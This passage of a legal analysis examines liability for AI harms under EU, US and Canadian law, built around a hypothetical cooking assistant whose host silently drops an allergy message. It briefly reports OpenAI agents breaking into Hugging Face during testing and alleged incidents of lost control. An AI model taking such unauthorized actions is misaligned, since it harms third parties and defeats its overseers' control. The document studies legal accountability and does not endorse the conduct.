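| Question | Article | Answer for the cooking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Did the product reach the EU market after December 8, 2026? | 2(1) | Yes, assuming a launch in January 2027 |
| Is it a product? | 4(1) | Yes, as software, though the business may argue that a recipe is only information |
| Does the law cover the damage? | 6 | Yes, as personal injury |
| Was the product defective? | 7 | Very probably |
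| Who made the product or a component? | 4(10), 8(1) | The business made the assistant. The host and the developer arguably made components. |
| Was the component within the manufacturer's control? | 4(5) | Yes, because the business chose the host and connected to it |
| Does a defence apply? | 11 | Probably not for the business; the host has an arguable one |

### The cut-off date and national laws

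The Directive originally covered products that reached the market "after 9 December 2026", which left out anything launched on that day. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a recent correction changed this to "after December 8". The old 1985 directive still applies to earlier products. It doesn't mention software, so someone hurt by an app released in November 2026 would first have to argue that the app is a product.

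An update can bring an online service launched before the cut-off under the new rules. According to recital 40 in the preamble to *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, a product substantially modified by an update counts as newly released on the day of the change. Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. If the cooking business had launched in mid-2026 and switched to a very different model in 2027, the user could argue that the new rules apply, but a small bug fix wouldn't be enough.

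EU countries must also pass national laws to put the Directive into effect by December 9, 2026, and many are late. By Reed Smith's count in late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, and the other twelve had published none. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on December 4, Januschewsky (2026) complains in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

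The European Commission can act against late countries, starting with a letter that gives the government two months to respond. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) describes this procedure for other directives. The procedure does little for an injured person in the meantime. A directive can't by itself impose duties on a private company, so an Austrian user would have to rely on Austria's existing law, which the courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

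### Whether a bad recipe is a defective product

Recital 13 lists AI systems as an example of software and covers programs that customers use through the cloud, so it doesn't matter that the user never installed anything. The same recital excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, which gives the business its first possible argument against liability.

A newspaper column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader was hurt. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in the advice and not in the physical newspaper. The cooking business could argue that a recipe is also advice.

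That argument would probably fail. The user complains that the software lost a message and then answered as if it had never arrived, which a printed cookbook cannot do. The business would have a better case if the assistant had processed every message but given the wrong cooking time for chicken, because that error is much closer to the one in the horseradish column.

Article 6 of the EU Product Liability Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. The user can claim medical bills and lost income, but compensation for pain depends on national law. Only individuals can claim, so a restaurant that lost customers because of a bad recipe could not.

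A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, its users, and the effect of other connected products on it. People who ask for recipes can be expected to mention allergies. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" probably won't help the business much, because under recital 31 a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

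The Directive sets no acceptable failure rate for products with probabilistic outputs. In the invented tests of the cooking assistant, the host's version suggested peanuts in 15.5% of runs, which surely makes it defective. The reference deployment suggested them in 0.5%. People may not be entitled to expect a chatbot to be perfect, but one dangerous recipe in 200 is a lot for someone who could die from it, so a court might well find even the reference version defective for this use.

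The host can raise its context limit after the accident without conceding a defect, because under Article 7(3) a later improvement does not by itself show that the earlier version was defective.

### Whether the host is liable too

The cooking business is the manufacturer of the assistant, because it developed the app and sells it under its own name. Article 8(1) makes it liable for the whole product, including any defective component integrated within its control. So it has to pay for injury caused by the host's truncation, even if it did not know about the truncation.

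The user may also be able to claim from the host if the hosting is a "related service". Article 4(3) defines this as a digital service integrated into or connected to a product, without which the product couldn't perform at least one of its functions. Article 4(4) counts related services as components. Hosting seems to fit, since the assistant can't write recipes without it. The recitals give similar examples, such as live traffic data for a navigation system.

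The host would not be very convincing if it compared itself to an internet access provider, which recital 17 excludes. An internet provider delivers the user's text unchanged, while the host decides how much of it reaches the model.

The host has a better objection based on the wording of Article 8, which makes the "manufacturer of a defective component" liable. Article 4(15) lists component manufacturers and providers of related services as separate kinds of company, so the host could argue that it is only a service provider and that the user should claim from the business. Recital 17 doesn't settle the matter, because its aim of extending strict liability to related services would be partly met even if only the business had to pay.

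But the host would still have to explain why its own software isn't a component. It runs an inference engine, a chat template and a parser, and sells access to them. Under recital 13, software supplied as a service counts as a product. A court would probably find the host liable by one route or the other.

The host is liable as a component manufacturer only if its component is also within the business's control. Under Article 4(5), that includes components the business integrates itself and those it authorizes someone else to integrate or supply. The cooking business connected its app to the host, so the host's component meets this test. A backup host's component would probably meet it too if a gateway picked that host, since the business agreed to let the gateway choose.

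If the app instead let users connect their own model service, a user hurt by a fault in that service would have to claim from the service's provider rather than the app's manufacturer. According to recital 18, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible.

If both the business and the host are liable, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, so the user can collect the full sum from either. Article 15 forbids both from limiting this liability in their terms of service.

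When a manufacturer is outside the EU, Article 8 also makes the importer or an authorized representative liable or, if there is neither, the company that handles storage and shipping. This rule was designed for shipped goods, and an American host that EU customers reach directly over the internet may have no importer, representative or shipping company. It will therefore often be more practical to sue a business in the EU.

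### The defences

The host's best defence is Article 11(1)(f), under which a component manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. The host could point out that the business left the record of a life-threatening allergy in the running conversation. In the invented tests, adding the allergy to the system prompt prevented nearly all the failures.

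Raising the host's context limit worked about as well, so the defect is attributable to both companies. The Directive doesn't specify whether partial attribution is enough for a component manufacturer to escape liability. If it were, component manufacturers could escape whenever a more careful design would have caught their mistake, and joint liability would have little effect. A court is therefore more likely to require proof that the defect was essentially the business's doing.

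The host's defence could be much stronger if the business had chosen a cheaper service with a limit of 8,192 tokens, or had switched truncation on, because the host could then fairly say that it was following instructions. Even a clear notice on the host's website would help, because a service that behaves as advertised may not be defective.

The business might instead argue that the defect arose after launch. Suppose the assistant worked properly when it launched in January, and the host quietly lowered its limit in March. Under Article 11(1)(c), a manufacturer normally isn't liable if the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence when the defect is within the manufacturer's control and is due to software, a related service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification. The business then has to pay for a change it didn't make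 and may not have known about. That seems harsh on the business, but the user had even less chance of noticing the change.

Companies can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given scientific knowledge at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew. This defence would not work here because silent truncation is well documented. Finland will continue to exclude the defence, according to Reed Smith.

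The defendants' most promising argument may be that the user was partly at fault, since Article 13(2) lets courts reduce or refuse compensation in that case. A judge will want to know why someone with a peanut allergy cooked a recipe that contained peanuts. The user could lose a good part of the claim if the peanuts were plainly listed as an ingredient, though the mistake is easier to forgive if they were listed as "satay sauce".

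### When quantization makes a host the manufacturer

A host that changes the weights can become liable in another way. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, Article 4(18) calls a modification substantial if it meets two conditions:

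- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

The AI Act's one-third compute indicator doesn't apply here, so even quantization can count. Kadadekar's worst cases, in which a quantized model refused far fewer harmful requests, would probably meet both conditions if the developer hadn't foreseen the change. Formats with smaller effects probably wouldn't. Because the effect varies from copy to copy, a court would need tests of the copy the host ran.

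A developer that publishes its own 4-bit version, or recommends one, has presumably foreseen the change. That would make it harder to treat the host as a manufacturer of the model, although the host could still be liable for a defective component. A host that did become the manufacturer could avoid liability under Article 11(1)(g) by proving that the defect lay in a part it hadn't modified, for instance if it had quantized the weights but a bug in the developer's chat template caused the injury.

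A court will probably not hold a developer responsible for every stranger's quantization just because the model has an open license. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and an open license authorizes everyone to modify the model. Read literally, this would make the developer responsible for those modifications and let the strangers escape Article 8(2). But the aim of Recital 39 is to hold whoever makes a substantial modification responsible for it, and giving general permission is different from approving a particular change. A developer that works closely with a host on its quantized version would have a weaker case for avoiding responsibility.

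### The developer of an open-weight model

Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes weights for research should qualify, and so should volunteers who write an inference engine. If a business builds such software into a commercial product, then under recital 15 the business is liable for defects in the software, and the original developers are not.

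Companies that give away weights will find it harder to qualify for the open-source exemption. Recital 14 treats software as commercial if the supplier charges for it or takes personal data in exchange for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. Free supply can also be commercial, because Article 4(7) covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business. A company that releases weights to attract customers to its paid service is arguably supplying them in the course of business. The company could argue that the free download and the paid service are separate, and the text doesn't clearly rule this out.

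The model must also be free and open-source software, which recital 14 describes as software whose source code is openly shared and which users can freely use, modify and redistribute. Models with restricted licenses, such as Llama 3's, may not qualify. It is also debatable what counts as the "source code" of a set of weights, since nobody wrote the numbers by hand.

The Directive doesn't define software, so it is unclear whether weights count as software at all. Weights are a file of numbers that does nothing until a program loads it, which makes them look like the excluded "content of digital files". But they determine nearly everything the assistant says, and excluding them would exempt the part of an AI system most likely to behave unexpectedly. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer should remain liable for a product designed with the ability to develop unexpected behavior, so treating weights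 as software fits the Directive's purpose better.

Whether weights count as software may not matter much for the cooking assistant. Article 4(4) defines a component as "any item, whether tangible or intangible", so weights can be a component without being software. A commercial developer that argued that its weights were only data would also give up the open-source exemption, which applies only to software. The question matters more when someone downloads the weights and runs them at home, because then they may not be part of a larger product.

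In the cooking case, the developer probably owes nothing anyway, because the official weights handled the full conversation well and the defect came from the host. If a host had damaged the weights after their release, the developer could argue that the defect arose later and outside its control. The user might reply that the developer could still publish updates, which Article 4(5) counts as control. But a developer can't force anyone to install an update, and recital 51 takes that into account.

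### When the developer or the business runs the model

The user's options depend on which company runs the weights. The table uses the three kinds of fault an engineer would use and assumes that courts treat hosting as a component.

| Who runs the weights | Serving fault | Model fault | Application fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent host | Business and host | Business; developer, unless exempt; perhaps the host | Business |
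| Developer | Business and developer | Business and developer | Business |
| Business itself | Business | Business; developer, unless exempt | Business |

The least obvious entry is the host's possible liability for a model fault. To the business, the host supplies one component, a service that turns prompts into replies. If the replies are dangerous, that component may be defective even if the host ran the weights perfectly. The host has a stronger defence under Article 11(1)(f) in this case, because it can argue that the business told it which model to run.

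A developer that serves its own model for a fee clearly cannot use the open-source exemption for that service. It is also responsible for both the weights and the serving stack, so its liability does not depend on which of them failed.

A business that runs the weights itself has no inference provider to share liability with for a serving fault. If it had installed vLLM and run into the Kimi K2 template problem, it couldn't expect vLLM's volunteer developers to pay. It might have a claim against Moonshot, which distributed the template with the weights, if Moonshot was acting commercially.

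### What the injured person has to prove

Under Article 10, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. That would be very difficult for someone who has only a chat transcript and a hospital bill, so the Directive helps in two ways.

The first is disclosure under Article 9, which allows a court to order a defendant to hand over relevant evidence once the claimant has made the claim plausible. The order can require the defendant to compile documents that don't exist yet and to present them in a form that a non-specialist can understand. Courts must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a host's configuration.

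These disclosure rules apply to defendants, and Recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the user sues only the cooking business, it can't hand over serving logs it doesn't have, so suing the host as well may be the easiest way to get them.

The second kind of help is a set of presumptions, which the defendant can try to rebut. The court must presume a defect if

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
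- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If a product has a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court must also presume the causal link. Under Article 10(4), claimants who face "excessive difficulties" because a case is technically complex need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. According to Recital 48, machine learning can create such complexity, and claimants should not have to explain how the AI system works.

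The cooking assistant's user has a good case that the error was an obvious malfunction. The transcript shows that the assistant suggested a recipe with peanuts after a message about a peanut allergy, and an allergic reaction is the typical result of such an error. The user can claim against the business without knowing whether the fault was in the weights, the host or the app, because the business is liable for the whole product. The source of the fault matters more in a claim against the host, because the user has to show that the host's component was defective.

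A missing log won't necessarily count against the defendant. If the host deleted its records after 30 days under its normal policy, it may have nothing left to disclose, and it isn't clear that the first presumption applies. Recital 46 extends the second presumption to products that lack legally required logging. That could help the patient in the emergency-call case, but the law doesn't require recipe apps to keep logs.

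The lower standard of proof could matter a great deal in AI cases because national courts often require a high degree of probability. If a comparison with the reference deployment showed a 75% chance that the host's serving stack caused the harm, that might fall short of the usual standard but should count as "likely", although the Directive doesn't attach a number to the word. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may go further than the Directive permits.

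The user has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Users rarely know which host an app uses, so the three years may start later for a claim against the host than for one against the business. In most cases the right to compensation ends ten years after the product reached the market.

### How the companies divide the bill

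After paying the user, the business can seek recourse from the host under Article 14, and it then starts to matter which layer was faulty. Suppose a court awards the user €60,000 and the business pays it all. To recover any of it, the business has to show that the host was also liable and then persuade a court that the host should bear a certain share.

The Directive's presumptions are meant to help people who claim compensation for an injury, so the business probably cannot use them against the host. It might try to rely on Article 5(2), which also allows claims by someone who has taken over the injured person's right. Otherwise, it needs evidence of the token sequence, the host's settings and the layer swaps, which the user could do without.

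Even excellent evidence won't establish each company's exact share of the cost, because either company could have avoided the accident. The Directive leaves the shares to national law, and a court might consider who knew about the limit, who could have fixed the problem more cheaply, and whether a contract already divides the cost.

### Lost money, privacy and false statements

Many kinds of AI harm fall outside the Directive. Recital 24 excludes pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination unless they come with one of the covered kinds of damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear its AI agent's losses. Under the Directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand would have to pay if the agent injured someone, but not if it only lost their savings. A person who lost savings would have to rely on contract law,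 negligence or another national rule, which the Directive leaves in place.

LG München I (2026), a May 28 judgment by a regional court in Munich, shows what such rules can do. The case concerned two publishers that Google's AI Overviews had linked to scams. Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" to one publisher's name. The AI summary then answered the query with a yes and tied the publishers to unrelated companies, though none of the pages it linked to made that connection.

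The court ordered Google to stop repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It treated the summary as Google's own content rather than a list of other people's pages, because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court also rejected the argument that users could check the links. Under the German rule it applied, the publishers didn't have to show that Google was at fault.

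The German ruling on Google's AI Overviews was an injunction to protect the publishers' reputation, so it doesn't decide anything about damages or defective products. It may also not last, since Google planned to appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) suggests that the reasoning could apply to every AI answer engine if it survives.

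The ruling would be harder to apply to a chain of separate companies. Google controls the model, the servers and the search page, so the court didn't need to ask which layer had produced the false connection. Like Google, the cooking business introduced an AI and offered it to users, but it can't influence the model's algorithms. The ruling suggests that the developer or the host would be liable if control is what matters, but that the business would be liable if presenting the answer as its own is enough.

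A court in Berlin took a different view on June 1. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results because users understand the results as summaries of other websites and the search engine only provides the technical framework. The two cases involved different legal claims, so the decisions don't strictly conflict, but their reasoning is hard to reconcile.

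### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims under national fault rules, to help with cases that product liability leaves out. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

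*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the rules to cover the testing and development of AI as well. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also links the renewed interest in liability rules to recent incidents with AI agents, including some during testing.

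The Product Liability Directive leaves a gap because it applies only once a product is on the EU market or in commercial use in the EU, and only individuals can claim. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, the main victim was a company and the model chiefly responsible was unreleased, so Hugging Face would have to seek compensation under other laws.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right MEP who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. That is a reasonable argument against more rules on how companies build AI, but the Act does little for people who have already suffered a loss. The Munich court noted that, under the Act, the two publishers could only have complained to a market surveillance authority.

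## Who can be sued in the United States and Canada

The United States and most of Canada have nothing like the EU's Product Liability Directive, so an injured person relies mainly on state or provincial law, much of which comes from judges. In the cooking case, an American user would have a strong claim against the business and a reasonable one against the host. The developer would probably owe nothing, because its weights worked. If one of the companies were bankrupt, the amount the user could collect would vary a lot between states. No court in either country seems to have ruled on a company that only hosts someone else's model, so lawyers have to infer such a company's liability from cases about other products and roles.

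### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | What the user must show | Does it matter which layer failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, didn't take reasonable care, and so caused the injury | Yes, because each company answers for its own carelessness |
| Strict product liability | The product was defective and the defect caused the injury | Not for the maker of the whole product, but it does for a component supplier |
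| Breach of warranty | The product didn't live up to an explicit or implied promise | Not much, since the promise is about how the product performs |
| Consumer protection | An unfair or deceptive practice caused a loss | Not much, since these claims often turn on what the company told customers |

The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of an AI bill, illustrates negligence with an imaginary company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars and skips some safety tests to save money. A car reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping, and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian can win by proving the elements in the table, but the software company may reply that the carmaker should have included a manual override. In the cooking case, a host could similarly reply that the business could have stored the allergy information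 separately.

The user has to show that each element is more likely true than not. An excess fraction above 50% can help show causation, but it doesn't show that anyone was careless, because even a careful host can have a bug. California courts ask whether the carelessness was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. This test helps the user when either of two companies' faults would have been enough to cause the harm alone, because neither company can avoid liability just by pointing to the other's fault.

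In many states, a plaintiff claiming strict liability for a design defect must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This should be easy to prove when the defect is silent truncation, since the host could have returned an error instead.

Warranty claims are less promising. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, implies a promise that goods are fit for ordinary use, but a cloud app may not count as goods. An explicit promise is more useful: if the business had advertised that its assistant remembers allergies, the user could base a claim on that promise no matter which layer lost the message. Consumer protection laws can also cover false advertising, but they are often a poor way to recover hospital bills. For example, Florida's law excludes claims for personal injury.

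### When a component supplier is liable

Many American courts follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by a private body of lawyers and judges. Under section 5, the supplier of a component is liable for harm caused by the finished product in either of these situations:

- The component itself was defective, and that defect caused the harm.
- The supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

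A host that drops messages without notice fits the first situation fairly well, if courts accept that its service is a component of a product. The host could argue that a context limit is an ordinary feature and that the business should have picked a service with a higher limit. As in the EU, that argument would be stronger if the host had published the limit.

The second situation can apply even when the component works perfectly. If the host's engineers helped design the assistant and advised the business to keep allergy information in the running conversation, the host might be liable for that design. If the host only sold the business standard access, it probably wouldn't be liable.

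### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The closest American ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, the company's app, which imitates fictional characters and other people.

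Google was partly a developer and partly a host. The founders worked on a language model called LaMDA at Google before leaving to start the company. According to Garcia, the app's underlying model was first built at Google, and Google later supplied the cloud hardware that ran it.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, so product liability didn't apply. The court treated the app as a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia's complaints about missing age checks and chatbots with human mannerisms were about the app's design. The court accepted that the conversations may have done the harm, but reasoned that the alleged design defects had made them possible. It also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

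The component claim against Google also survived. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. The court took this alleged level of involvement as support for the claim that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models. It said that Character.AI's use of technology similar to what Google had made public would not be enough. It also contrasted an earlier case, in which a company's work with a carmaker to design car seats did not amount to substantial participation.

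The court mentioned the chips as evidence that Google had helped to integrate its own models, and it didn't hold that renting out chips makes a company a component manufacturer. I therefore think Garcia's lawyer read too much into the ruling when telling Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that it was historic for Google to face liability as a supplier of digital infrastructure. An independent host that had no part in creating the model is further from the second situation in section 5 than Google was, though a bug in the host's own software would still expose it to the first.

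The court also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google aided and abetted the app's maker, Character.AI. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance, and routine business services don't count. Garcia pointed to internal Google research on the dangers of its models, and the court found that, on the facts alleged, Google had tailored its services to Character.AI's needs. A host that sells the same API to everyone and doesn't know the cooking assistant exists should be safe from this claim.

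For negligence, the court found it enough that the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk they could control. That reasoning could help a user sue a host, which has no contract with the user but does control its context limit.

The order found nobody liable. On a motion to dismiss, a court assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides whether they could support a claim. Google denied creating or managing any part of the app. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that the judge's uncertainty about a new technology influenced the outcome, so other courts may be less receptive to similar claims.

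Garcia's evidence never reached a jury. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a filing on January 7, 2026 showed that all the remaining defendants had agreed to settle, and that they also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case.

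### Air Canada's chatbot

In the best-known Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable, though for a small sum. A customer in British Columbia was booking flights after a grandmother's death when the chatbot on the airline's website replied that customers could apply for a reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

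The customer had to prove negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline owed the customer a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. The tribunal found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and that customers had no reason to double-check one page against another. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

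Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the tribunal didn't need to know to rule against the airline. A deployer can therefore lose even if no one identifies which layer was at fault. The tribunal said the airline was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) wrongly attributes those words to the airline.

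The decision has limited weight because it comes from a small-claims tribunal whose rulings don't bind courts, and because Air Canada submitted very little evidence. The claim depends on carelessness, so a deployer would have a better defense if it had tested its chatbot thoroughly and could prove that the host had changed a setting overnight. It would need records to show this. When Air Canada failed to show what the reduced fare would have been, the tribunal assumed that the missing evidence wouldn't have helped the airline.

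For a physical injury, most Canadian provinces also require proof of negligence, even against a manufacturer, unless the user has a contract claim against the seller. Quebec is closer to the EU, since its Civil Code makes manufacturers liable for safety defects without proof of negligence. A pending Ontario case may clarify liability for generated text. Schneier describes the suit, which the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac brought against Google after its AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. As in the Munich case, though, the court may not need to distinguish the host from the developer.

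### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system acted on its own and that no human or company caused the result. Baker Botts, a law firm, notes that the law took effect on January 1, 2026. The law should cover all three companies in the cooking case. A host arguably uses a model by running it, and a host that quantizes the weights has also modified the model.

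Defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others. The host couldn't argue that the model chose peanuts by itself, but it could point out that the reference deployment occasionally suggested peanuts too, so this recipe might have contained them anyway. This evidence about causation would be weak here because the host's version suggested peanuts far more often.

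TechNet, an industry group, objected that California's bill would create strict liability and didn't explain how courts should handle causation when several companies are involved. The first objection seems overstated, since an injured person still has to prove negligence or some other claim. The second is fair, because the law stops the host and the business from blaming the model's autonomy but not from blaming each other. According to the California Legislature's analysis, no court had tested the autonomy defence before the bill passed, so the law may not change the outcome of many cases.

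### How the AI LEAD Act would divide liability

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on September 29, 2025. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as still in committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

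The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates the system, for themselves or for others. Deployers would be liable as developers only if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The harms covered include financial and reputational injury, which the EU Directive mostly leaves out.

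Several rules deal with cases in which both are involved:

- A court must dismiss the deployer if the developer is in the case and able to pay, and the deployer isn't liable in its own right.
- If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. It can then try to recover the money from the developer.
- If both contributed to the harm, each is "jointly and severally liable" for the portion its own conduct caused. This wording is confusing, because joint and several liability normally covers the whole sum.

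The second rule would matter most for open-weight models. An American business that built its product on a foreign developer's model could be liable for a fault in the weights.

The bill is less clear about serving faults. A host is a deployer because it operates the model for others. A shortened context limit counts as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it and it changed something like the system's function or design. If the change doesn't meet both conditions, the host might escape liability, and so would the developer, because its weights worked. But the bill's definition of an AI system is broad enough that it could include the host's serving software. The host would then be the developer of that software, just as the cooking business is the developer of the assistant.

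Researchers at Harvard have proposed another division, based on medieval English law about animals. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), they compare a low-risk chatbot to a pet, whose owner pays for the damage it does. They compare an open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified to a fox, which nobody owns. The fox comparison doesn't suit a hosted model very well, because the host runs a particular copy and the business sells a particular app, even though the published weights may have no single owner.

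### Whether Section 230 protects a host

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being treated as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider." This is why a forum usually isn't liable for its users' defamatory posts. An inference provider could argue that it is in a similar position, because the developer supplied the weights, the user supplied the prompt, and its servers only ran the computation.

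The host's argument works only if somebody else provided the information. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Neither the developer nor the user wrote the peanut recipe, which didn't exist until the host's servers generated it. The argument is even weaker for a serving fault, because the host's own truncation helped make the recipe dangerous.

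Section 230 also applies only when a claim treats the service as a publisher or speaker. In 2021, a federal appeals court let parents sue the maker of Snapchat over a feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving, because the claim was about the app's design. The cooking assistant's user could similarly bring a claim about software that discards messages. A host would have a better chance of protection under Section 230 if the assistant had copied a dangerous recipe word for word from someone else's website. Schneier makes a similar distinction, comparing AI summaries that rewrite other people's words to newspaper articles.

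### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state thus blames how OpenAI handled the models as well as the models themselves. It also alleges deception. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control but had publicly disclosed only 27.

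In its suit against OpenAI, California has less need to identify one faulty layer because the company controlled both the models and the test environment. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta wants court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. The court orders could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. Hugging Face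 would need to bring its own case to recover damages, because this suit is not a claim for its losses.

### Whether Congress will override state law

Congress can preempt state law, meaning that a federal statute overrides it. Several drafts from 2026 would do this for some AI laws:

- In June, two House members from different parties proposed a three-year bar, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* says it would cover state laws "targeting the development of AI models".
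- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill with a duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws.

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a third proposal, which would make it easier for injured people to sue developers. None of these proposals seems to have become law by early December 2026.

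The House wording would probably not preempt ordinary negligence claims, because negligence law isn't specific to AI. California's ban on the autonomy defence is more likely to be preempted because it singles out AI, though the ban also covers companies that only use AI. The AI LEAD Act would preempt much less, overriding state law only where the two conflict and allowing states to give stronger protection.

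### What the cooking assistant's user could collect

The user should probably sue both the business and the host, since the invented tests implicated both.

As in the EU, the business may argue that a recipe is only information. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a strict liability claim by people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, because the information in a book isn't a product. But the court suggested that software might be a product if it fails to do what it was designed for. The user should therefore focus on the lost message, just as Garcia focused on the app's design, and add a negligence claim in case the product argument fails.

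The host's logs should be easier to get than in the EU, because either side in an American lawsuit can normally demand relevant documents from a company that isn't a defendant. The host could delete its logs before then, so the user's lawyer should still ask it to save them.

Suing both companies also protects the user if one of them can't pay. Suppose the user's medical bills and lost income come to $100,000, and a jury adds $200,000 for pain and suffering. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the host, which is bankrupt, and 40% to the business. The amount the business owes would then vary widely by state.

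| State | Rule | What the business owes |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Each company is liable for the whole sum | $300,000 |
| California, negligence | Each is liable for all financial losses but only its own share of pain and suffering | $180,000 |
| California, strict liability for a single defective product | Companies in the product's supply chain are each liable for the whole sum | $300,000 |
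| Texas | A company pays only its own share unless it bears more than 50% of the fault | $120,000 |
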